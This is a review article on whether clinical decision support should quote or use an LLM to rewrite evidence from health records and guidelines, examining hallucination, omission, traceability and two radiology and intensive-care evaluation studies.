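# Quoted or Rewritten Evidence in Clinical Decision Support: Readability, Accuracy and Traceability

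## Quoted and rewritten evidence: what each gives a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient or clinical question. Some of it works on coded data. For example, a program may check a new prescription against a patient's list of allergies and raise an alert. But much of what clinicians need exists only as free text. Software can find the relevant sentences and show them unchanged, or it can rewrite them using a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can read a document and write new text about it. The rewritten version is usually easier to use, but it can contain information that is not in the source.

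The quoted or rewritten text comes from patients' electronic health records (EHRs) and from clinical guidelines. An EHR holds the notes that doctors, nurses and therapists write after visits, operations and telephone calls. Clinical guidelines are medical bodies' recommendations for diagnosing or treating a whole group of patients. A doctor considering a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs the guideline to see which patients generally benefit, and the notes to see whether this patient has a history of bleeding.

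*CERC*, a paper on a tool for extracting clinical text, cites a review that found clinicians did not pursue almost half of their questions about patient care, partly because they lacked time and partly because they doubted that the information was available. Attempts to shorten the search for answers predate LLMs. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* tested an algorithm that identified drug treatments and preventive measures for four diseases in the research literature, and compared the results with the recommendations in a commercial reference product.

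### Why notes are hard to read in a hurry

Unlike guidelines, clinical notes accumulate without an editor. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file at 730,968 emergency department visits in one US health system. The median visit had 5 notes and 1,735 words on file in 2006, when the system introduced its EHR, and 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take almost four hours, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*. These counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals. Emergency physicians often take on three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about twenty minutes per patient for reading notes, examination, tests and treatment.

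Part of the bulk of patient records is repetition. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. The test misses paraphrase, so the true share is probably higher. Steinkamp and colleagues do not blame the people who copy, because the software requires a new document for every visit and every author, and copying keeps relevant facts in view. But the next reader has to work out which statements are still current, and an error can spread through a record until there are too many copies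 to correct.

Clinicians also use abbreviations that readers often misinterpret. *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of German hospital discharge summaries, found abbreviations in 92.0% of the diagnosis sections. Some were ambiguous, such as "CA", which could stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or circa. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites an Australian study in which hospital staff correctly interpreted only 43% of the common abbreviations in surgical admission notes. Knowing the field does not guarantee a correct reading. *No BLT*, a 2026 review, describes studies that tested health professionals on acronyms from their own or another specialty, and no participant got all of them right.

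The worst difficulty with quotation is that it can leave out context. To interpret a clinical term, the reader needs to know whether the writer affirmed or denied it, how certain the writer was, when it applied, and whether it concerned the patient or a relative. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* singles out these features because each can drastically change how relevant a term is. This information is often in a heading or a neighboring sentence, where software can miss it too. ConText, a widely used set of rules for detecting such cues, searches only the sentence containing the condition for trigger phrases such as "no signs of". *ContextD*, an adaptation for Dutch, explains that a condition without a trigger is treated by default as present, recent and the patient's own. An old ulcer would therefore be classified as recent if the only sign of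 its age were two sentences away.

### One invented note, three versions

Extractive evidence consists of exact words from the source, which the software selects without adding any of its own. Abstractive evidence is new text that a model writes from the source by rewording, shortening, combining or inferring. In *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues (2023) distinguish extraction, which shortens a document by leaving parts out, from abstraction, which shortens it by reformulating it. A snippet is one short piece of either kind of evidence. Some evidence falls between the two, such as a quotation with its abbreviations spelled out.

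The following case is invented. A 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, where a physician who has never met her finds an irregular heartbeat. Before prescribing a blood thinner, the physician wants to know whether she has bled in the past. Her record holds this note from March 2024:

> Hx GIB 2021 on naproxen. EGD: duodenal ulcer, clipped. Rpt EGD 2022 healed. Off NSAIDs since GIB. Hgb 13.1, no melena. Mother CVA age 80.

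In plain English, she had gastrointestinal bleeding in 2021 while taking naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller (NSAID). An endoscopy found an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and a doctor closed it with a clip. A second endoscopy in 2022 showed that it had healed. She has avoided NSAIDs since the bleed, her hemoglobin is normal, and she has no black stools, which would suggest fresh bleeding. Her mother had a stroke at 80.

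Decision support could show the physician any of these:

- **A raw sentence:** "EGD: duodenal ulcer, clipped."
- **A good rewrite:** "She bled from a duodenal ulcer in 2021 while taking naproxen. The ulcer had healed by 2022, and as of March 2024 she had taken no NSAIDs since the bleed."
- **A bad rewrite:** "She has a bleeding duodenal ulcer and takes naproxen."

The raw sentence is copied directly from the note, but it gives no date or outcome, so the physician has to open the note to interpret it. The good rewrite draws on four of the note's sentences and answers the question. The bad rewrite presents a resolved problem as a current one, and a physician who believed it might withhold a drug that would protect the patient from a stroke.

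Nearly every word in the bad rewrite has a counterpart in the note, so a quick glance at the source might not expose the error. A hallucination is a statement in generated text that its source does not support. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) cites a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination combines concepts from the source into something that conflicts with it, as the bad rewrite does. An extrinsic hallucination adds content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as "a bacterial infection caused the ulcer". A real error can be as small as one word. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), a physician testing a commercial summary tool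 reported that a cardiology note described a narrowed heart valve as severe and the generated summary called it moderate.

The line between inference and hallucination is not sharp. "Naproxen probably caused the ulcer" is a sensible inference that nobody wrote in the note. Ando and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if a medical professional could infer it from the record, and they acknowledge that earlier work was stricter. Choices like this help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, attribute this range to differences in task and evaluation method. To interpret a study's rate, readers need to know what it counted as a hallucination.

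### Five measures that can disagree

*Usefulness* is how far a clinician judges that a text helps with the decision at hand. *Faithfulness* is whether everything in the text has support in its source. An *omission* is clinically important source content that the text leaves out. *Traceability* is whether a reader can get from a statement to the exact passage it rests on. *Verification* is the act of checking the statement against that passage, and what matters about it in practice is the time it takes. Here is how four ways of showing the invented note would fare:

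| Text shown | Usefulness | Faithfulness | Omission | Traceability | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sentence, with a link to the note | Low | Complete | Date, healing, end of NSAID use | Yes | Short, but the reader needs the rest of the note anyway |
| Whole note, quoted | Moderate: all there, in shorthand | Complete | None | Yes | None beyond the reading |
| Good rewrite, no link | High | Complete | None that matters for bleeding | No | Long: the passage could be in any of several hundred notes |
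| Bad rewrite, with a link to the note | High, until someone checks | Fails | Date, healing, end of NSAID use | Yes | Short |

The text in the bottom row is dangerous because a physician who did not follow the link could in good faith rate it as very useful. It is short, clear and bears directly on the decision. The reliability of a usefulness score therefore depends on how carefully the rater checked the source.

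Rating tools for generated summaries score most of these qualities separately. The nine-item instrument in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) includes separate scores for whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful and cited (has appropriate references to the original notes). Seven physicians used it to rate 779 summaries. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, put accuracy and utility in different groups.

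Checking a rewrite against the note does not reveal what the rewrite left out. Suppose a rewrite read only "She bled from a duodenal ulcer in 2021 while taking naproxen." A physician could confirm all of it in the note and still not learn that the ulcer had healed. Kahl and colleagues point out that in real summaries, missing information is harder to detect than invented information. It can also do as much harm. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a summary that leaves out a reason not to use a drug. However, what counts as an omission depends on the decision. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses the term only for missing content that safe and effective care requires. A rewrite can leave out the mother's stroke if the question is about bleeding, but perhaps not if it is about the patient's own risk of stroke.

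Tests of the nine-item instrument give some idea of how long a full check takes. Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes per summary to read the source notes (about 3,000 words for a typical patient), read the summary and fill in the scores. That is more than half of an emergency physician's twenty minutes, and the charts were a small fraction of the usual size. A link to the exact passage should make checking much faster. Without one, checking can use up whatever time the summary saved, a risk that *Large language models in healthcare* also raises.

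### When the note itself is wrong

An exact quotation proves only that someone entered those words in the record. Suppose the author of the invented note had copied "Off NSAIDs since GIB" from an older note, and the patient had since started taking ibuprofen, another NSAID, for a sore knee. The quotation would be exact and the link would work, but the physician would wrongly believe the patient was off NSAIDs.

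Errors of this sort are common. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients of three US health systems. Of 22,889 who had read their own notes, 21.1% believed they had found a mistake, and about 9% believed they had found a serious one. One patient, sober for six years, was still recorded as a social drinker. Another had entered recovery, but the history still described active drug use. Both records present a past problem as a current one, as the bad rewrite did, but people made these errors without a language model. The percentages are a rough guide to how often notes are wrong, because they rely on patients' own judgment and only 21.7% of those invited answered the survey.

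Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, had stronger evidence because they recorded the visits. They compared 49 notes by 11 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinicians with transcripts of the visits. Close to half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates are the cause, because they fill a note with ready-made findings that the clinician is supposed to correct. The notes also left out most of the issues that patients had raised themselves.

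Clinicians don't record everything they know in the notes. Ando and colleagues found that 39% of the information in Japanese hospital discharge summaries came from outside the notes of that hospital stay. Of that outside information, 11% came from no document that they could identify, and probably came from the physician's memory or reasoning. Software that reads only the notes cannot quote such information, and any version a model supplies is a guess.

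Neither quoting nor rewriting makes an unreliable source reliable. The original wording preserves some clues to how old the information is, such as a date or a phrase repeated word for word in ten notes, and a rewrite can remove them. But a rewrite that draws on several notes can show that two of them conflict, which a single quoted sentence cannot do.

### From timelines to generated text

Before LLMs, tools for overloaded records mostly arranged, selected or linked existing content. *V-Model* describes several, including LifeLines and KNAVE-II, that laid out a patient's history on a timeline. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews HARVEST, among other systems, which placed a patient's problems on a timeline and linked each to the notes that mentioned it. A cancer tool in *Interactive Exploration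 of Longitudinal Cancer Patient Histories Extracted From Clinical Text* provided full traceability by letting the reader select a detail about a tumor and see the passages behind it. A few programs wrote prose. BabyTalk, for example, produced summaries for nurses in neonatal intensive care, using structured data rather than notes.

The review by Keszthelyi and colleagues covers 128 articles on summarizing patient records, published from 2005 to 2022. Visual design was the most common approach, with 59 articles, compared with 13 on extractive summarization and 19 on abstractive summarization. All the abstractive systems it lists as using machine learning date from 2018 or later. Almost nine in ten articles described methods that ignored uncertainty, and more than half described methods that discarded information about time, so confusing past and present problems is an old weakness of these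 tools. Only 11 articles described a system in clinical use.

LLMs made rewriting practical because they take instructions in ordinary language, where earlier systems needed training for each task, and because they can now read enough text at once. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (2023), Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues asked a model whether a note showed that a patient was at risk of a given condition and, if so, why. Radiologists mostly preferred the model's answers to sentences that an older method had retrieved, partly because the retrieved sentences tended to come with irrelevant text. The ability to read long records came later. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle 8,192 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), including both the notes and the summary. Patterson and colleagues put the median emergency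 chart of 2022 at 98,308 tokens. By late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could handle 400,000.

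## Radiologists compare model-written evidence with retrieved sentences

Radiologists often read emergency brain scans knowing little of the patient's history. To help fill that gap, Ahsan and colleagues built software that searches the patient's notes for evidence supporting a diagnosis the radiologist enters. In one version, an LLM wrote the evidence, and in the other, the software copied sentences from the notes. Radiologists rated both.

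The study used older LLMs: its first version, from 2023, tested Flan-T5 XXL, and the version that Ahsan and colleagues published in 2024 added Mistral-Instruct. Both models are small by current standards. The researchers needed models that could run in-house because privacy rules and hospital policy prohibited sending patient notes to an outside company. The models' error rates shouldn't be taken as current, but the study's design is still worth examining because it shows how hard it is to compare quoting with rewriting without comparing other things too.

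### Two prompts instead of one

The LLM processed the notes in pieces of a few hundred words. For each piece, the first prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether the patient was at risk of the diagnosis. If the LLM answered "Yes", a second prompt requested an explanation. Another pair of prompts was used to check whether the patient already had the condition and, if so, to extract its signs. The LLM produced no snippet after a "No", so the number of snippets depended on what it found in the record. Researchers later reused these prompts to supply evidence to a risk model for intensive-care patients.

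A single prompt that asked for the verdict and the reasons together did not work. On 40 notes from patients without the condition, the two models answered "No" only 7.5% and 27.9% of the time. With two prompts, they answered "No" for all 40.

The models gave reasons for their wrong answers, and some of the reasons were absurd. Mistral-Instruct listed Tylenol, a cool bath, ice packs and a fan as possible risk factors for pneumocephalus (air inside the skull) in one patient. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help. For a patient with a feeding tube, a model wrote that the tube could come out of the body "and into the brain", so the patient might develop encephalitis. Ahsan and colleagues suspect that the prompt biased the model toward supporting whatever diagnosis the prompt named. When they told the model to output "N/A" if there was no evidence, it mostly output "N/A".

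The score of forty out of forty is less impressive than it looks because the absent diagnoses in these trials were random billing codes, and a random disease is easier to rule out than one a radiologist already suspects from a scan.

### How the baseline chose its sentences

The extractive baseline relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and a value of 1 means they are the same.

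For each diagnosis, GPT-3.5 first listed risk factors, which for stroke included hypertension, smoking and drug abuse. The software put the list into a sentence of the form "Risk factors of stroke include…" and computed its embedding with ClinicalBERT, one of the models trained on clinical text in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019). It then compared that embedding with the embedding of every sentence in the patient's notes and returned the 20 closest sentences. It always returned 20, however many relevant sentences the record held, and Ahsan and colleagues admit that the number was arbitrary.

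### What the radiologists rated

Half the cases came from MIMIC-III, a database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues built from the records of critical care patients at one large hospital and described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). The other half were emergency patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All had undergone brain imaging within 48 hours of arriving and had roughly ten or more notes. A radiologist listed the diagnoses discussed in their scan reports. To save rating time, Ahsan and colleagues dropped any diagnosis with more than 20 pieces of evidence, which probably removed some of the patients with the most to summarize. They then sampled eight patient-diagnosis pairs from each source. The 16 pairs involved about 21 notes each, compared with a median of 359 in the emergency charts that Patterson and colleagues counted.

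Three radiologists from the research team rated the snippets. They imagined that they were reading an emergency scan and were worried about the diagnosis in question. For each snippet, they checked whether the note supported it and then scored its relevance from 0 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). The paper gives two figures for how long this took, about nine hours and about 16. Agreement between the raters was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but it was measured on ten snippets about a single patient.

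| System | Useful or very useful, MIMIC-III | Useful or very useful, Boston | Hallucinated | Relevant notes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% | 58.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| ClinicalBERT baseline | 34.4% | 39.7% | None, by design | 80.4% |

Flan-T5's lead over the baseline comes entirely from the top score. In the MIMIC-III cases, radiologists rated 22.2% of its snippets "very useful", compared with 7.5% of the baseline's sentences, but they rated more of the baseline's sentences just "useful".

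These are shares of what each system returned, and the systems returned different amounts. Flan-T5 produced 184 snippets over the 16 pairs, while the baseline returned about 320 sentences, at 20 per pair. Applying the shares to these totals gives about 55 useful sentences from the baseline and 28 useful snippets from Flan-T5 in the MIMIC-III cases, and about 64 and 57 in the Boston cases. Some of the baseline's sentences may have repeated one another. Still, a radiologist who read all of them would have seen at least as much useful text as Flan-T5 offered, mixed with far more that was useless.

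The last column of the table comes from a separate test. Radiologists looked at what 20 Boston patients were diagnosed with over the following year, then marked 200 earlier notes that contained evidence for those diagnoses. The yes-or-no prompt used to filter out nonsense also removed real evidence, and Mistral-Instruct, which had the best usefulness scores, missed four in ten of the marked notes.

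### Why they preferred the rewritten text

The radiologists mostly preferred Flan-T5 because it was precise and concise. For one patient it wrote "The patient has a TBI" (traumatic brain injury). The baseline returned a passage in capital letters that listed the TBI along with orthopedic injuries, a liver laceration and orders for pain control.

The radiologists preferred the baseline in three cases. In one, half of Flan-T5's evidence was useless. In another, it missed essential evidence about radiation therapy, apparently because the query used "chemoradiation necrosis" where doctors more often write "radiation necrosis". Changing the query fixed the omission.

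In the third case, the query was demyelination, a loss of the insulating sheath around nerve fibers, which can look like a tumor on a scan. The baseline returned sentences from a pathology report showing that the patient had a glioma, a brain tumor. The LLM prompts asked only for reasons to believe the diagnosis, so they were unlikely to turn up evidence against it. The baseline matched sentences by topic, which helped it find that evidence in this case.

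A good deal of the evidence from both systems was true but hardly relevant, and a test of faithfulness alone would count it as a success. The radiologists scored 23.0% of Flan-T5's snippets in the MIMIC-III cases and 18.5% in the Boston cases as weakly correlated with the diagnosis. The baseline's figures were about 21% in both. In one snippet, the evidence for pneumocephalus was a motorcycle accident. The accident makes a head injury more likely, and a head injury can let air into the skull, but a radiologist looking at this patient's scan learns almost nothing from it. Ahsan and colleagues note that such evidence may be right about populations but of little use for an individual.

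### Plausible inventions

Flan-T5's hallucinations tended to fit the query. When asked about demyelination, it produced "axonal degeneration" and "numbness and tingling in the arms and legs". A doctor would expect both in such a patient, but neither was in the record. For another patient, it made up a history of the condition the radiologist had asked about. Someone who knows the disease well could find these errors easier to believe than random ones.

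Invented snippets also took a long time to rule out. The software highlighted sentences in the note that closely resembled each snippet, but it often missed the right one, and for an invented snippet there was no right one. Radiologists spent an average of 35 seconds on each Flan-T5 snippet and 21 on each baseline sentence. Invented snippets took 129 seconds because the radiologists had to go over the note several times before they could be sure. If the 35-second average includes invented snippets, as it seems to, they accounted for about a third of the time spent checking Flan-T5's snippets, although they were less than a tenth of the total. Each genuine snippet would then have taken about 25 seconds, not much longer than a baseline sentence.

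Mistral-Instruct's 4.9% error rate does not hold for other tasks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives rates of 23% to 25% for four models, including a version of Mistral-Instruct, on reports of operations to remove clots from brain arteries. Most of those errors named the wrong side or the wrong vessel. The two studies may have counted errors differently, but dense reports that repeatedly specify left or right are harder to restate. Newer models still hallucinate. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in about 6% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote when summarizing general texts.

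Doctors also add unsupported material to summaries. *Reverse Probing* (2026) describes a dataset in which two medical experts checked patient summaries against the accounts of hospital stays they were meant to condense. Doctors' summaries averaged 2.86 unsupported passages, compared with 1.14 for an LLM's. The doctors may have drawn some of this material from other sources, which the LLM could not do.

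### Confidence as a filter

If software could detect invented evidence, it could withhold it. Ahsan and colleagues first considered checking each snippet for a similar sentence in the note, but rejected this because it penalizes good rewriting. For example, "The patient has had multiple heart surgeries" was true of one patient, but its embedding was not close to that of the source sentence, which listed a repeat bypass operation and a replacement valve in abbreviations.

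They also measured the model's confidence in two ways. Likelihood combines the probabilities that the model assigned to its words as it wrote them. For consistency, they had the model answer the same question 20 times with some randomness and averaged the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of answers. When the evidence was real, the answers were mostly variations on one fact, such as "vascular calcifications". When it was not, the answers covered unrelated things, and one set included a pulmonary embolism, a heart murmur and the statement that the patient did not smoke.

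Both measures separated invented from real evidence with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real snippet has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, with only about 17 of the 184 snippets (9.4%) invented.

An AUC covers every possible cut-off, but a working filter needs a single one. Ahsan and colleagues did not choose one, but a rough calculation indicates how many real snippets a filter might remove. If the scores of real and invented snippets follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is exactly 0.9, a cut-off that catches 90% of the invented snippets would also remove about 30% of the real ones. For Flan-T5, that means losing about 50 real snippets to remove 15 invented ones, on top of the notes that the first prompt had already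 missed. The actual loss might be smaller, because the AUC was somewhat above 0.9. Confidence also rose with rated usefulness, so the lost snippets would tend to be the less useful ones.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reports that Google's Flan-PaLM reached 82.5% accuracy on medical exam questions when the researchers withheld the 45% of answers on which it was least consistent.

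Later work suggests that an AUC of 0.9 is optimistic for other settings. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.78 for likelihood in question answering. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tested different scores on clinical summaries, and its two results for Qwen3-8B were 0.586 and 0.697. By the calculation above, a filter with an AUC of 0.7 would discard about 70% of the real evidence. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model could abstain when it was unsure whether a patient should stop a drug, but accuracy improved only marginally. The model's confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong.

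Token probabilities are also sometimes unavailable, because some companies that host models return only the answer. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) faced this problem and instead measured how often the answer changed when the prompt was reworded. Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler, but *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. Measuring consistency doesn't require probabilities, but it takes 20 answers instead of one and cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

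### Better wording or better selection?

The two systems differed in which facts they selected, as well as in whether they quoted or rewrote the evidence, and the baseline selected facts poorly. The ratings are therefore not enough to conclude that clinicians find rewritten evidence more useful than quoted evidence.

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested how well different methods find the right document for a query. A method scores 1 for ranking the right document first, one half for ranking it second, and so on down to tenth place. On medical transcriptions with keyword queries, ClinicalBERT averaged 0.129, compared with 0.768 for the best general-purpose embedding model and 0.694 for BM25, a standard keyword search formula. Mikkelsen attributes ClinicalBERT's low score to its having been trained to fill in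 missing words, which left the embeddings of almost all texts pointing the same way. Two documents chosen at random had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so there was little to rank them by. The main tests used a different ClinicalBERT from the one by Alsentzer and colleagues, which also scored near the bottom in a follow-up.

Studies of real hospital notes also found that training a model on medical text does not guarantee good retrieval. In *Lessons Learned on Information Retrieval in Electronic Health Records*, Myers, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that a small general-purpose model beat every other model they tried, including much larger medical ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on MIMIC-III discharge summaries in *CliniQ*, where BM25 also did well. The hardest matches in their tests were implied, such as recognizing a blood pressure drug as a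 sign of hypertension. Much of the evidence a radiologist wants is implied in this way. Ahsan and colleagues knew they could have tried BM25 but lacked the expert time to rate another system.

Selection made a large difference for the query "sinus disease" (sinusitis). The baseline returned sentences about the heart, where "sinus" refers to the normal rhythm, and 90% of them were not useful. Flan-T5 used the correct meaning, and 80% of its evidence was useful. This query accounts for Flan-T5's entire lead in the Boston cases. Without it, the useful share was about 44% for Flan-T5 and 44% or 45% for the baseline. Mistral-Instruct's lead is too large for one query to explain, but it also selected its own facts and stopped when it had no more, while the baseline had to return 20 sentences.

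The LLM copied some of its evidence from the notes instead of rewriting it. One example Ahsan and colleagues give of Flan-T5's concision is a list of heart disease, mini-strokes and aneurysms, copied with the note's abbreviations. The baseline returned the same list with a flu vaccination, an allergy and several headings attached, because notes are so badly formatted that software struggles to tell where a sentence ends. In that case, Flan-T5 gave the radiologists a better-trimmed quotation.

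The study did not test the effect of wording alone. That would have required the radiologists to rate the same facts both in the LLM's wording and in the source passage.

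## Rewritten evidence against raw note sentences in intensive care

McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, compared rewritten snippets with raw sentences more directly. Ahsan and colleagues had used a different search method for each, and the one that chose the quoted sentences was weak. McInerney and colleagues ranked both by the same method, so a gap in the ratings is less likely to come from bad search.

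Several researchers worked on both studies, and both used Flan-T5 XXL to write the evidence. The model dates from 2022, so its error rate is also out of date.

The software is for intensive care doctors who have a few minutes to read a patient's chart for the first time. It covers cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs, which the researchers treat as interchangeable with congestive heart failure). They cite a US estimate that cancers, infections and vascular disorders account for about 75% of the harm from misdiagnosis. They mainly want to reduce delays in diagnosis, so the software has to find evidence while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

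### How snippets become a risk estimate

Flan-T5 searches the patient's past reports with the two-step prompt from the earlier study. The queries are the three diagnoses and a list of risk factors that a clinician wrote, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia and night sweats for cancer. Each report yields at most one snippet per query. The software tags each snippet with its query and the report's age in days, so that the next model has some information about time.

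That next model is a neural additive model. An ordinary neural network mixes all of its input together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much one sentence contributed. An additive model scores each piece of input separately and combines the scores with simple arithmetic:

1. ClinicalBERT converts a snippet into a list of numbers. The model multiplies these by a second list, which it has learned for each diagnosis, and adds up the products. The result is one score per snippet and diagnosis. A positive score raises the risk and a negative score lowers it.
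2. For each diagnosis, the model averages the scores of all the patient's snippets.
3. It adds the average to a baseline, which is the log odds of the diagnosis among the training patients. The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).
4. It converts the total back into a probability.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of snippet $j$ on diagnosis $i$, $E$ for the number of snippets and $b_i$ for the baseline. The risk is then

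$$p_i = \sigma\left(b_i + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} s_{ij}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

To rank the snippets, the software averages the squares of each snippet's scores over the $Q$ diagnoses (here three):

$$R_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} s_{ij}^2$$

$R_j$ measures how far a snippet moves the log odds from the baseline, in either direction. Squaring gives more weight to a snippet that matters a lot for one diagnosis than to one that matters slightly for several.

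The three snippets below are about an invented patient. Consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid, and the ejection fraction is the share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

| Snippet | Pneumonia score | Pulmonary edema score | Cancer score | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe." | +2.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 1.98 |
| "The patient has a low ejection fraction." | −0.9 | +2.1 | 0 | 1.74 |
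| "The patient is tired." | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 |

If 20% of the training patients had pneumonia, the baseline is −1.39. The three pneumonia scores average 0.6, so the total is −0.79 and the risk is about 31%. With the X-ray snippet alone, the total would be −1.39 + 2.4 = 1.01 and the risk about 73%. The software shows the clinician this 73% risk beside the X-ray snippet. The tiredness snippet comes last because it hardly changes the risk.

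Because the snippet scores are averaged, seven more LLM-written snippets with a pneumonia score of zero would have lowered the average to 0.18 and the risk to about 23%, although nothing about the patient had changed. McInerney and colleagues chose an average over the more usual sum because the number of snippets varied from patient to patient and the average worked better. They noticed that the single-snippet risks looked inflated, possibly because strong evidence had to make up for snippets that contributed nothing. When clinicians judged whether a snippet's effect on the risk made sense, the researchers asked them to focus mainly on the direction of the effect.

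The model also ignores how one piece of text can change the meaning of another. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025), which presents a newer classifier built on the same averaging principle, gives the example of a lab value that looks normal until the reader knows the patient's age. Adding scores for pairs of text pieces improved that classifier's predictions in only 10 of the 20 reported configurations, so the simpler version may predict nearly as well.

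The additive design guarantees that the score beside a snippet is the one that went into the risk. But the LLM can still misstate the report when it writes the snippet, and a false snippet is scored in the same way as a true one.

To train the model, the researchers needed to know when each patient's diagnosis became certain. Billing codes come too late, because hospitals assign them at the end of a stay, so the researchers used an LLM, Flan-T5, to extract confident diagnoses from later reports. Clinicians found that roughly 80% or more of these were correct for each of the three conditions, but did not check how many diagnoses the LLM had missed. An early prompt produced "pneumonia" from some reports that ruled pneumonia out, which the researchers fixed by adding the option to "write none".

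### Four clinicians and 24 patients

The study compared three versions of the tool:

- Rewritten evidence ranked by risk, as described above.
- Raw sentences ranked by risk. Here the additive model scored the last 1,000 sentences of the record instead of the LLM's snippets.
- Rewritten evidence ranked by confidence, using the likelihood measure from Ahsan and colleagues' study, adjusted for length.

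Four clinicians from the research team reviewed 24 patient cases from MIMIC-III. Up to three clinicians saw each case, each using a different, randomly assigned version of the tool. The clinician first read the chart, which took almost three minutes on average, and skipped the case if the chart already stated one of the diagnoses. Otherwise, the clinician estimated how likely each diagnosis was before seeing the tool's output. The tool showed snippets one at a time. The clinician rated at least two and could ask for up to ten, but most stopped at about three per case.

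Averaged over the clinicians, 37.8% of the rewritten snippets ranked by risk were useful or very useful, compared with 25.6% of the raw sentences and 24.2% of the rewritten snippets ranked by confidence. The paper gives a percentage and a total for each clinician, from which the counts follow:

| Clinician | Rewritten, ranked by risk | Raw sentences, ranked by risk | Rewritten, ranked by confidence |
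|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) |
| 2 | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 3 of 6 (50.0%) |
| 3 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (41.7%) | 4 of 20 (20.0%) | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |
| Pooled | 20 of 53 (37.7%) | 13 of 56 (23.2%) | 10 of 55 (18.2%) |

Three clinicians favored the rewritten evidence over the raw sentences, though Clinician 3 did so by only a small margin. Clinician 2 favored the raw sentences but rated only five of them, and a different rating on one would have reversed this preference.

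McInerney and colleagues write that the other two versions retrieved "significantly less" useful evidence, but they report no statistical test. A simple 95% interval for the difference between rewritten and raw evidence, calculated for this report from the pooled counts, runs from about −3 to +32 percentage points, so rewriting could have a large advantage or none. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every rating as independent, and one clinician's ratings of one patient's snippets are likely to resemble each other.

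The evidence for the ranking method is somewhat stronger. By the same calculation, ranking rewritten evidence by risk rather than by confidence has an advantage of between 3 and 36 points. Rewritten evidence ranked by confidence did no better than raw sentences ranked by risk. Order plausibly matters at least as much as wording to a busy clinician who reads only the first three snippets.

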